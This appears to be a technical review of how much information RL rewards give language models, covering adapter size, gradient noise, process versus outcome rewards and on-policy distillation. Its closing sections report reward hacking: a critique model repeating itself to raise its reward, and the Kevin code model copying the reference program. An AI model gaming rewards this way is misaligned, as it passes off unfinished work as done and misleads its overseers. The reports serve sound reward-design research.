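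As a check, Ord compares the size of GPT-4 with its training data. A trillion parameters at 30 bits each can store 30 trillion bits, or 3 bits for each of the 10 trillion training tokens. This is probably an overestimate, since networks don't use every bit of every parameter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained all the weights of a small network to memorize random text and measured 3.95 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 would store about 0.4 bits per token on Ord's figures, which is still 4,000 times the limit for reasoning problems with 10,000-token answers.

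Ord stresses that these are upper limits and that some bits are more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board has little value, whereas success or failure nearly always matters to the task. Ord argues that reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth, and that the shortage of information will show up as a lack of breadth. The bit count alone can't establish this hypothesis about what models learn.

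### Why small adapters can be enough

If rewards carry so little information, a network should need few parameters to store what it learns from them. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tests this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds a small trainable correction:

$$W' = W+\gamma BA.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together form the adapter. The rank is the number of columns in $B$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-1 correction to it has 8,192 trainable numbers.

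In theory, the form of the policy gradient limits how much a model can learn from each episode. Each gradient estimate is the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled text, multiplied by the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. The model generates the text before receiving the reward, so, given the training history, only the advantage can carry new information about what the reward favours. If the advantage takes one of $M$ values, an episode provides at most $\log_2 M$ bits about the reward function, regardless of the size of the network.

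One of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, or one bit per attempt. A rank-1 adapter for the model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 3 million parameters. An earlier estimate found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which gives the adapter a capacity of about 6 million bits, far more than necessary. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, was trained on 5.3 million episodes, so its rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits by the same count, which would also fit in a small adapter.

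Rank-1 adapters did match full training in this experiment and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In a larger run with Qwen3-8B on harder problems, the learning curves were almost identical for full training and every adapter size. But in supervised training on large collections of example conversations and worked solutions, low-rank adapters fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank, as if they had run out of capacity.

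The one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradients. A method that also learned to predict its observations could gain much more information from each episode, as Thinking Machines Lab points out.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the adapter much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the directions in which each weight matrix already acts most strongly and recombines them with fixed random matrices. The only trainable numbers are the coefficients on these random matrices, and all layers can share them, so an adapter can have as few as one parameter.

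They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO and, for comparison, with supervised fine-tuning on worked answers.

| Trainable parameters | Accuracy with GRPO | Accuracy with supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The adapter's thirteen 16-bit parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, which produced 90,000 rewards. The adapter could therefore store only a tiny fraction of the information those rewards might have conveyed, so most of the ability must already have been in the frozen model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

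The size of the gain depends on the baseline. In another table in the paper, which takes its baseline from earlier work, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Much of the 15-point improvement in the main result may therefore come from adjusting to the prompt or answer format. The 13-parameter version in that table was trained on harder problems, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full training.

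The result also depends on the model. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems before.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, trained TinyLoRA adapters on ten models and compared GRPO with a search that uses no gradients. It tries a setting of the parameters, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of all the results so far to choose the next setting. With up to four parameters, the search matched or beat GRPO. On average over the larger models, it passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 attempts, while the GRPO runs used 101,000. (This was for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. The search optimized that accuracy directly, and GRPO could not.)

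Both methods learn from right-or-wrong results, so each can learn at most one bit per result. The search learns more from each result because it pools them all, which is practical with four parameters but not with millions.

### What a small adapter shows

The low-rank results are consistent with the one-bit limit, but they don't confirm it, because a small adapter would also be enough if the training signal were rich and the required change were simple.

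*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a rank-32 adapter on an original model to copy the token probabilities of a version already trained with rewards. With only 100 problems, the adapter matched the reward-trained model's accuracy on two mathematics tests for all four pairs of models. The adapter had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model. This small adapter was sufficient even though copying a probability for every token provides far more information than one reward per answer.

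*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) offers another explanation. In most reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it has just written. This text is already probable under the model, so the updates may concentrate in a few directions.

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a small student project, compared rewards for the final answer with rewards for each step or token. Rank-1 adapters matched full training in each case, but the runs were too short to support Gernitis's conclusion that the information in the reward doesn't determine the rank needed. They covered 1,600 episodes of at most 1,536 tokens, so even at one bit per token the total would be about 2.5 million bits. A rank-1 adapter for a model of this size has about a million parameters and could hold most of that.

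Adding parameters to an adapter can help or harm training for reasons unrelated to how much information the adapter can store. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), some 1.5-billion-parameter models gained more reward in a day of training at rank 256 than at lower ranks, while a model specialized in mathematics became unstable. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found stable accuracy at low ranks and a collapse at rank 128 and above. An adapter large enough to store the information can still learn slowly, and a larger one can fail to train with the same settings.

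### Secrets that rewards did not teach

Tan and colleagues measured the stored information directly. They gave a small language model questions such as "What is the code of user80400?", whose answers appeared only in the training labels. Some codes had two digits, or 6.6 bits, and others had eight, or about 26 bits. They trained the same kind of adapter with supervised learning or GRPO, then measured how many fewer bits each answer took to encode with the trained adapter than with a random guess.

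Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% in the eight-digit codes, while GRPO stored none in either case. Tan and colleagues attribute GRPO's failure to how rarely the model guesses a code correctly, but the two-digit and eight-digit cases differ.

The one-bit limit is enough to explain why the model failed to learn the eight-digit codes. The model had at most 384 attempts at each code. Even if every attempt was a plausible guess, the rewards carried about a ten-thousandth of a bit of information in total, which is too little for any algorithm to learn the code.

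The model had 1,536 attempts at each of the most frequent two-digit codes. It initially gave the right code a probability of about 0.2%, so each reward carried about 0.019 bits, and the limit for all the attempts was about 30 bits, more than four times the information in the code. The model guessed some of these codes correctly several times, and a learner that wrote down rewarded answers would have known each one after the first success. Yet ten correct guesses of one code reduced its encoded length by only 0.48 bits under GRPO, because a few small gradient steps captured little of the available information.

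The limit on information from each episode depends on how unpredictable the reward is, while the SNR depends on how the estimator turns that reward into a direction for all the parameters. The learning rate then sets how far to move in that direction. A noisy gradient estimate is therefore different from a low limit on information.

The same study shows that rewards can teach specific answers when the model already produces them often. A rewarded answer contains the full text of the solution, so repeated rewards can make every token in it more likely. Both methods reached about 94% accuracy on new three-digit addition problems, but the supervised adapters stored about 193 bits specific to their 2,000 training examples, while the GRPO adapters stored about 57.

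### Are the reward's few bits more useful?

Morris and colleagues argue that rewards provide a cleaner signal than demonstrations. A demonstration contains many details that are irrelevant to solving the problem, such as its wording and layout, and supervised training teaches the model to reproduce them all. With reinforcement learning, the features that matter are correlated with the reward, while irrelevant ones vary at random, so their effects cancel over many attempts. A tiny adapter can then use its capacity for the features that matter.

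However, the updates to irrelevant choices cancel only on average. A successful attempt also strengthens the irrelevant choices made along the way, so a single gradient estimate is mostly noise even if the reward depends only on success.

In a simple model, a solution contains one decision that determines whether it is right and 1,000 irrelevant choices of wording, each a coin flip with its own parameter. The pass rate is $p$, which is also the baseline. If nearly all the noise comes from the wording, one reinforcement learning attempt has an SNR of $p(1-p)/250$. Supervised training on a fresh correct solution whose wording is as random as the model's own has an SNR of $(1-p)^2/250$.

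| Pass rate | SNR with rewards | SNR with correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00004 | 0.0039 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.00036 | 0.00004 |

Random wording makes both supervised learning and reinforcement learning noisy. Supervised learning has a large advantage when the model usually fails, but reinforcement learning has a large advantage when the model usually succeeds, because failures then show clearly what to avoid.

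Suppose all the demonstrations come from one writer, who always makes the same 1,000 choices. At a 50% pass rate, the supervised gradient is the same every time, so its SNR is infinite, but 99.9% of its squared length goes towards copying the writer's style. More examples won't cancel this part, because it is signal for the supervised objective. An adapter with very few parameters may not be able to copy the style and learn the useful decision at the same time. This could explain why the 13-parameter adapter did worse with supervised training, although Morris and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They trained on answers from another source, and acknowledge that the model's own answers might give different results.

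### Training on the model's own correct answers

The effect of the writer's style disappears when a model trains on its own correct answers. In that case, supervised learning and REINFORCE can even give the same update, as Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove. Suppose the current model makes $N$ attempts, of which $N_+$ are right. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, the wrong attempts contribute nothing, and the REINFORCE gradient is

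$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{right}}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)
=\frac{N_+}{N}\left[\frac1{N_+}\sum_{\text{right}}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\right].$$

The expression in square brackets is the supervised update on the correct answers. As in the earlier example with one correct answer, it points in the same direction as the REINFORCE update but is longer, here by a factor of $N/N_+$. On a given batch, a suitable learning rate makes the two steps identical.

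This equality shows a problem with simply counting bits per token. Supervised training computes a loss on every token of these answers, but the model wrote them itself, so the only new information about the task is that they are correct. Since REINFORCE gives exactly the same gradient, the supervised loss also doesn't necessarily bury this information under next-token noise.

Corrêa and colleagues tested the value of this selection on puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. They repeatedly trained a model on its own solutions, keeping either only the valid ones or all of them. After five rounds, the model trained on 356 selected solutions solved 154 of 1,000 puzzles, up from 52 at the start. The model trained on 4,017 unselected solutions solved 79. The selection also favoured shorter solutions, so it provided somewhat more information than a right-or-wrong reward would.

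The equality holds only for a single step on fresh attempts. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared supervised training with GRPO over longer runs on counting problems, using the same questions and answer checker. Supervised training used correct answers that the original model had produced before training began, while GRPO generated new attempts at each of its 300 steps. With 19,200 attempts each on a mixture of easy and hard questions, GRPO reached 78.8% accuracy on new problems and supervised training reached 69.6%, up from 67.3% for the original model.

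On a subset of questions that the original model sometimes solved, GRPO led supervised training by 10.9 points. Generating fresh answers for supervised training in three rounds closed 3.2 points of that gap. The rest could come from GRPO generating new attempts much more often, using wrong answers, or giving extra weight to hard problems. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers in the mixed supervised set came from hard questions, and most of GRPO's gain on that set was on hard problems.

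GRPO mainly made the model more reliable. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the original model solved 98% at least once, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. Some of the improvement came from formatting. With random sampling, rewarding any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, while rewarding correct answers raised it to 70–77%.

A reward with no information can still change a model. When Chaudhry trained a model with random rewards, its accuracy under greedy decoding fell from 67.3% to 47.7%. This was only one run, but it shows that a model's behaviour can change a lot without the model learning much about the task.

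### When the model needs new information

Demonstrations clearly help more than reinforcement learning when a model lacks the knowledge to solve a task. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built a set of problems about diagnosing failures in AI training runs, with partial credit for incomplete answers. On the hard problems, supervised training on 1,200 correct solutions raised the score from 0.311 to 0.785. Fifteen steps of GRPO on the original model raised it only to 0.314, but a run this short doesn't show what longer training would achieve.

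They then applied 60 GRPO steps to the supervised model. The score on similar problems rose by 0.22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.51. Most of the remaining errors were the same in every attempt, so the rewards within a group hardly differed. This left GRPO with almost no information to learn from, even though the model still made many mistakes.

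## Does feedback on intermediate steps make a problem easier to learn?

Feedback on intermediate steps sometimes lets gradient descent solve a problem that it cannot learn from final answers alone. In artificial problems with simple steps and perfect feedback, the improvement can be exponential. Language models benefit too, but their feedback often comes from another model, which may reward the wrong behaviour.

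### A parity of pictures

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with small black-and-white pictures, each showing a straight line that slopes upwards (+1) or downwards (−1). Each example is a set of $k$ pictures, and its label is the product of their $k$ values. One network scores each picture, and a second combines the scores into an answer.

When trained on labels for individual pictures as well as for the whole set, the system learned the task within 2,500 steps. When trained only on the label for the whole set, it learned the task for $k=1$ and $k=2$, but at $k=3$ its accuracy was still no better than chance after 20,000 steps.

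A simplified network shows why the final label is a poor guide. Suppose the network multiplies $k$ scores, one per picture, each close to +1 or −1, and 55% of them have the right sign. The slope for one picture's score is that picture's correct label, multiplied by +1 for every other score with the right sign and by −1 for every other score with the wrong sign. Each of these factors averages only 0.1, so the useful part of the slope shrinks tenfold with each extra picture, while the overall size of the slope stays the same.

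| Pictures per example | SNR in the simplified network | Result with the final label only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No noise | Learned |
| 2 | 0.01 | Learned |
| 3 | 0.0001 | Failed |
| 4 | 0.000001 | Failed |

Labeling each picture removes the extra factors. These labels matter most at the start of training, because the final label becomes much more useful once the scores are fairly accurate. If 90% of the scores are right, the SNR for three pictures is 0.69.

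Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also measured the SNR in their real system before training, using only the part of the gradient that depends on the target. For the last layer of the picture network, the SNR was so small from $k=3$ onwards that sampling noise and rounding errors could hide the signal.

They also prove a limit on the informativeness of the gradient, the amount by which it varies between possible targets. The theorem replaces each picture with $d$ independent Gaussian numbers and assumes that its label is the sign of $u\cdot x$ for an unknown direction $u$. The informativeness is then at most of order

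$$G^2\left(\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{d}}\right)^{k},$$

where $G^2$ limits the network's mean squared sensitivity to its parameters, as in the theorem for parities.

The proof compares the labels that two possible directions would produce. If the directions have an inner product of 0.1, their labels for a single picture have a correlation of 0.064. The pictures are independent, so the correlation for a set of three is $0.064^3$, or about 0.00026. A high-dimensional space contains a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, and therefore as many nearly uncorrelated targets.

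The theorem doesn't predict exactly where training will fail. For $d=784$, the number of pixels in each picture, the limit falls only about fourfold between $k=2$ and $k=3$ if we ignore constants, and the true informativeness may be much lower.

Labels for single pictures also provide extra information, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise. A second experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which does isolate it, imitates a system that reads a news item and divides money among $k$ stocks. Each item predicts a rise in one stock, and the others rise or fall at random. The system can learn from the performance of all $k$ stocks or from a label that names the stock predicted to rise.

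Both methods have the same true gradient because the random rises and falls average out. But at the start of training, the mean squared length of the gradient estimate is about $k$ times larger when it includes all the stocks. Training with the label was faster, and for large $k$ the other method could not catch up in a reasonable time.

### Splitting a parity into steps

If bits are written as +1 and −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product. A learner can calculate the parity of eight bits by multiplying them in four pairs, multiplying the four results in two pairs, and then multiplying the last two results. This takes seven steps, and each step calculates the parity of two bits.

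Finding the right pair of values to combine in one step is much easier than finding all 32 bits of the parity at once. There are about $1.8\times10^{18}$ ways to choose 32 bits out of 64. If the parity is split into 31 steps, each step combines one pair from at most 94 earlier values, so there are at most 4,371 possibilities. The upper limit on the gradient's informativeness is inversely proportional to the number of uncorrelated targets, so it is far higher for a single step than for the whole parity.

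Identifying the set takes about 61 bits, which fewer than a hundred final labels could provide in principle, so the extra bits in the step labels cannot explain this advantage.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, can learn such a parity if it is trained with step labels. During training, the network receives the correct results of earlier steps as input, a method called teacher forcing. The number of updates needed to learn the parity of half the bits then grows polynomially with input length. With final labels alone, full-batch gradient descent needs exponentially many updates.

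When the network is in use, it has to rely on its own earlier results. Wies and colleagues show that its final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates each step would have if its inputs were correct. With 31 steps and an error rate of 0.1% on each, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time.

They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, an older language model. It easily learned the 32-bit problem with labels for the intermediate steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million training iterations.

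Wies and colleagues' theorem extends to every function computable in polynomial time. Such a function can be written as a circuit of simple operations, and the result of each operation becomes a label. But whoever writes these labels must already know a circuit for the function, which for a parity means knowing which bits matter. They leave open whether a small, fixed number of step labels could bring a similar advantage.

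*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn all the steps in a single update, given teacher forcing, a large learning rate and slightly more than order $d^2$ examples for $d$ input bits.

At first, the transformer gives equal attention to every earlier value. The slope of each attention weight then contains averages of the form

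$$\frac1n\sum_{\text{examples}} x_m\,x_i\,x_j,$$

where $x_m$ is the correct result of the step and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two earlier values. If these are the right pair, $x_m=x_ix_j$ and the average is exactly 1. For most other pairs it is a random number of about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, or 0.003 with 100,000 examples. The right pair therefore stands out clearly, and one large step moves nearly all the attention to it.

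Kim and Suzuki also prove that learning from final labels is hard on a finite dataset, but this result is much weaker. It requires more than order $d^{11}$ examples. For 64 bits, that exceeds the number of distinct inputs if we ignore constants, so their experiments are better evidence at this size. They trained transformers on 100,000 examples in which 32 of the 64 bits were relevant, using the full dataset for every update.

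| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Final label only | No progress |
| Step labels, with the model's own earlier results as input | Better on some steps, but no progress on the final answer |
| Step labels with teacher forcing | Solved |
| Step labels, with a filter that blocks later steps until earlier ones work | Solved one level at a time |

Step labels alone were not enough, because errors in early steps spoiled the inputs to later ones. Teacher forcing and the filter each prevented this. Kim and Suzuki prove that, with the filter, $\log_2 k$ updates are enough for $k$ relevant bits, which is five updates for 32 bits.

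### Outcome rewards and process rewards

In reinforcement learning, an outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward also depends on the intermediate steps. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on parities, again with a one-layer transformer.

With an outcome reward of +1 or −1, the expected reward is the correlation between the target and the model's average answer. The bound for supervised learning therefore also applies to the true policy gradient, whose informativeness is at most a constant divided by the number of uncorrelated targets. For random parities of 100 bits, this limit is about $10^{-30}$ times the constant. More attempts at each question cannot raise it, because the bound already averages over every possible attempt.

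With a process reward, Lyu and colleagues prove that the transformer can learn the whole chain in one update. In the first level of steps, the transformer writes +1 with a probability equal to the square of the average input bit, weighted by attention. Suppose there are 20 input bits, all with equal attention, and the correct result is $x_ax_b$. Apart from a constant, the part of the gradient that favours attention to bit $j$ is then

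$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar x\,x_a x_b\,x_j\big],$$

where $\bar x$ is the average bit. For $j=a$ this is $\mathbb{E}[\bar x\,x_b]=1/20$, and it is the same for $j=b$. For any other bit it is zero. Since attention has to add up to 1, the gradient raises the two relevant weights and lowers the rest.

The update uses only the sign of each slope. With a learning rate of 5, a single update puts 99.96% of the attention on the right pair.

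The later steps can improve in the same update because the reward for each result depends on whether it is correct given the values the model wrote before it. If the model wrongly writes −1 and +1, the correct next result is their product, −1, so the feedback is still useful. Supervised training without teacher forcing instead compares each result with a fixed correct chain, so labels for later steps are of little use until the earlier steps are right. Lyu and colleagues prove that the transformer then learns one level per update. They also show that reinforcement learning can become gradual in the same way if its rewards use the fixed chain. The speed therefore depends on whether later steps are graded against the model's own earlier values or a fixed chain, and not just on whether training uses rewards or labels.

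The proof relies on strong simplifying assumptions:

- Attention depends only on position, and a built-in mask limits each step to values from the level before it.
- The transformer's activation function suits the target, such as $z^2$ for parities.
- The target splits into identical operations on two values, and the reward judges every one correctly.
- The update uses the exact policy gradient, averaged over all inputs and attempts, and credits each step only with its own reward.

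The theorem for process rewards assumes that the gradient contains no errors, which makes the comparison with outcome rewards incomplete. A sign-based update takes the same size step whether a slope is tiny or large, so a weak outcome signal is a problem only if the gradient contains errors. The theorem therefore doesn't show how many sampled attempts real training would need. Lyu and colleagues' experiment confirmed the predicted signs for a parity of 16 out of 20 bits, but it did not include an outcome reward for comparison.

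Parities are also an extreme case, because getting one step right doesn't make the final answer more likely to be right when the other steps are random guesses. In many reasoning tasks, each correct step does improve the chance of success, so an outcome reward is informative, but it can still be very noisy.

Suppose a solution has $n$ independent steps, each with its own parameter and an 80% chance of being right, and the answer is correct only if every step is right. The baseline for each reward is its average. The SNR of a single attempt is as follows.

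| Steps | Pass rate | SNR with an outcome reward | SNR with a process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.097 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.12% | 0.0012 | 0.44 |

With 30 steps, the process reward has a signal-to-noise ratio about 360 times higher than the outcome reward. A failed attempt usually contains about 24 correct steps, but the outcome reward discourages all of them. The process reward encourages the correct steps and discourages only the mistakes.

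Process rewards can also change what a model learns. Uesato and colleagues (2022), cited by Lyu and colleagues, compared both kinds of feedback on mathematical problems and found that models needed process feedback to make few reasoning errors. A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and an outcome reward then reinforces the faults along with the rest of the attempt.

### A teacher that scores every token

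Checking every step of a real solution is difficult, but a stronger language model can provide detailed feedback automatically. In on-policy distillation, a smaller model (the student) writes its own answer, and a stronger model (the teacher) calculates how probable it would have found each token. The student's advantage for token $x_t$, which replaces the reward minus a baseline, is

$$\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

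If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the advantage is −3.9. If the teacher gives it 60%, the advantage is 0.18. Once the two models agree completely, every advantage is zero, so the noise disappears along with the signal.

The student trains on situations its own choices lead to, as in reinforcement learning, but gets feedback on every token, as in supervised learning.

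In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student model solves a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher model gives low scores to the tokens that begin the mistaken lines of reasoning. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the preceding text. An outcome reward would have penalized every token in the solution equally.

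Each token's score leaves out the token's effect on later tokens, so the gradient is not exactly the gradient of the total difference between the two models. Including later scores would be more correct mathematically, but Thinking Machines Lab found that it didn't improve performance. The earlier experiment with handwritten digits showed that credit from later rewards can add a lot of noise.

Thinking Machines Lab began with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after supervised training on 400,000 problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. The researchers extrapolate that reaching 70% with more supervised training would have taken about 2 million problems in total and 9 to 30 times as much computation as distillation, depending on whether the computation used to generate the teacher's examples is included.

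They also report results from the developers of the Qwen3 models, who compared distillation with reinforcement learning from a similar starting point.

| Training | AIME 2024 score | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

These figures reflect more than the effect of denser feedback. The teacher could already solve many of the problems, and the comparison leaves out the computation used to train it. Distillation also saves computation in other ways, for example by allowing training on unfinished answers. It works best when the student already gives the teacher's most likely tokens a reasonable probability, which is why Thinking Machines Lab started with supervised training.

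More recent work has found limits to the method. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about a later paper, describes the token-by-token estimate as surprisingly brittle on long tasks. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues note that it is unclear when this kind of feedback helps and when it hurts.

### When feedback on steps goes wrong

A process reward can have a high SNR and still train the wrong behaviour. Suppose that the checker in the 30-step example rewards the incorrect choice at one step. The SNR is still 0.44 for every step, but the gradient for that step points the wrong way. Training then makes the model reliably get that step wrong, which makes every final answer wrong too. As with any bias, a larger batch would not correct the checker's mistake. The outcome reward gives a far noisier gradient, but on average that gradient points in the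 right direction.

DeepSeek gave up on process rewards early in developing its reasoning model R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. They also wrote that using a model to score the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the trained model finds ways to earn rewards without doing the task well. Retraining the scoring model to prevent this would have complicated the whole process.

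DeepSeek instead used fixed rules to check answers in mathematics, programming and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training continues. For general questions without a reliable check, DeepSeek did use reward models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. R1's success shows that process rewards are not necessary for strong reasoning, at least when the starting model can find some right answers by itself. A reliable process reward might still have helped.

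*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a case of reward hacking. The researchers trained a model to judge answers and write critiques of them, with a process reward for critiques that resembled human ones. When the reward measured how many of the human points the model included, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also penalized irrelevant points worked for a while, but later in training the model began to repeat the same critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then had the scoring model check for repetition first.

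Rewarding changes in a measure of progress can prevent this kind of exploitation. Wies and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell on when extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Suppose a function $\Phi$ scores each state, and a step from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Over an episode, the intermediate scores cancel, so the extra rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one. If every episode ends with the same score, the model cannot increase its total extra reward by repeating itself or in any other way. A poor choice of $\Phi$ may slow learning, but it cannot change which policy is best. This guarantee requires a correct outcome reward for the task itself.

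Distillation depends on its teacher in a similar way. Thinking Machines Lab calls the distillation signal "unhackable" because the student can score well only by producing outputs to which the teacher assigns high probability. This prevents the student from exploiting a separate reward model, but the student also learns to copy the teacher's mistakes.

Models can also exploit outcome rewards. *Kevin* (2025) describes training language models to write fast code for graphics processors. A smaller model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. When none of its genuine attempts worked, only the copies earned a reward, and comparison within the group reinforced them further. With GRPO, if one attempt in eight cheats successfully and the others earn nothing, the cheating attempt gets a weight of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each.

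The researchers switched to a stronger model that could solve more of the problems without shortcuts. On some tasks, it still rewrote only the easy operations and left the compute-intensive ones unchanged. The researchers therefore added a rule that gave no reward to any program that used the original operations.
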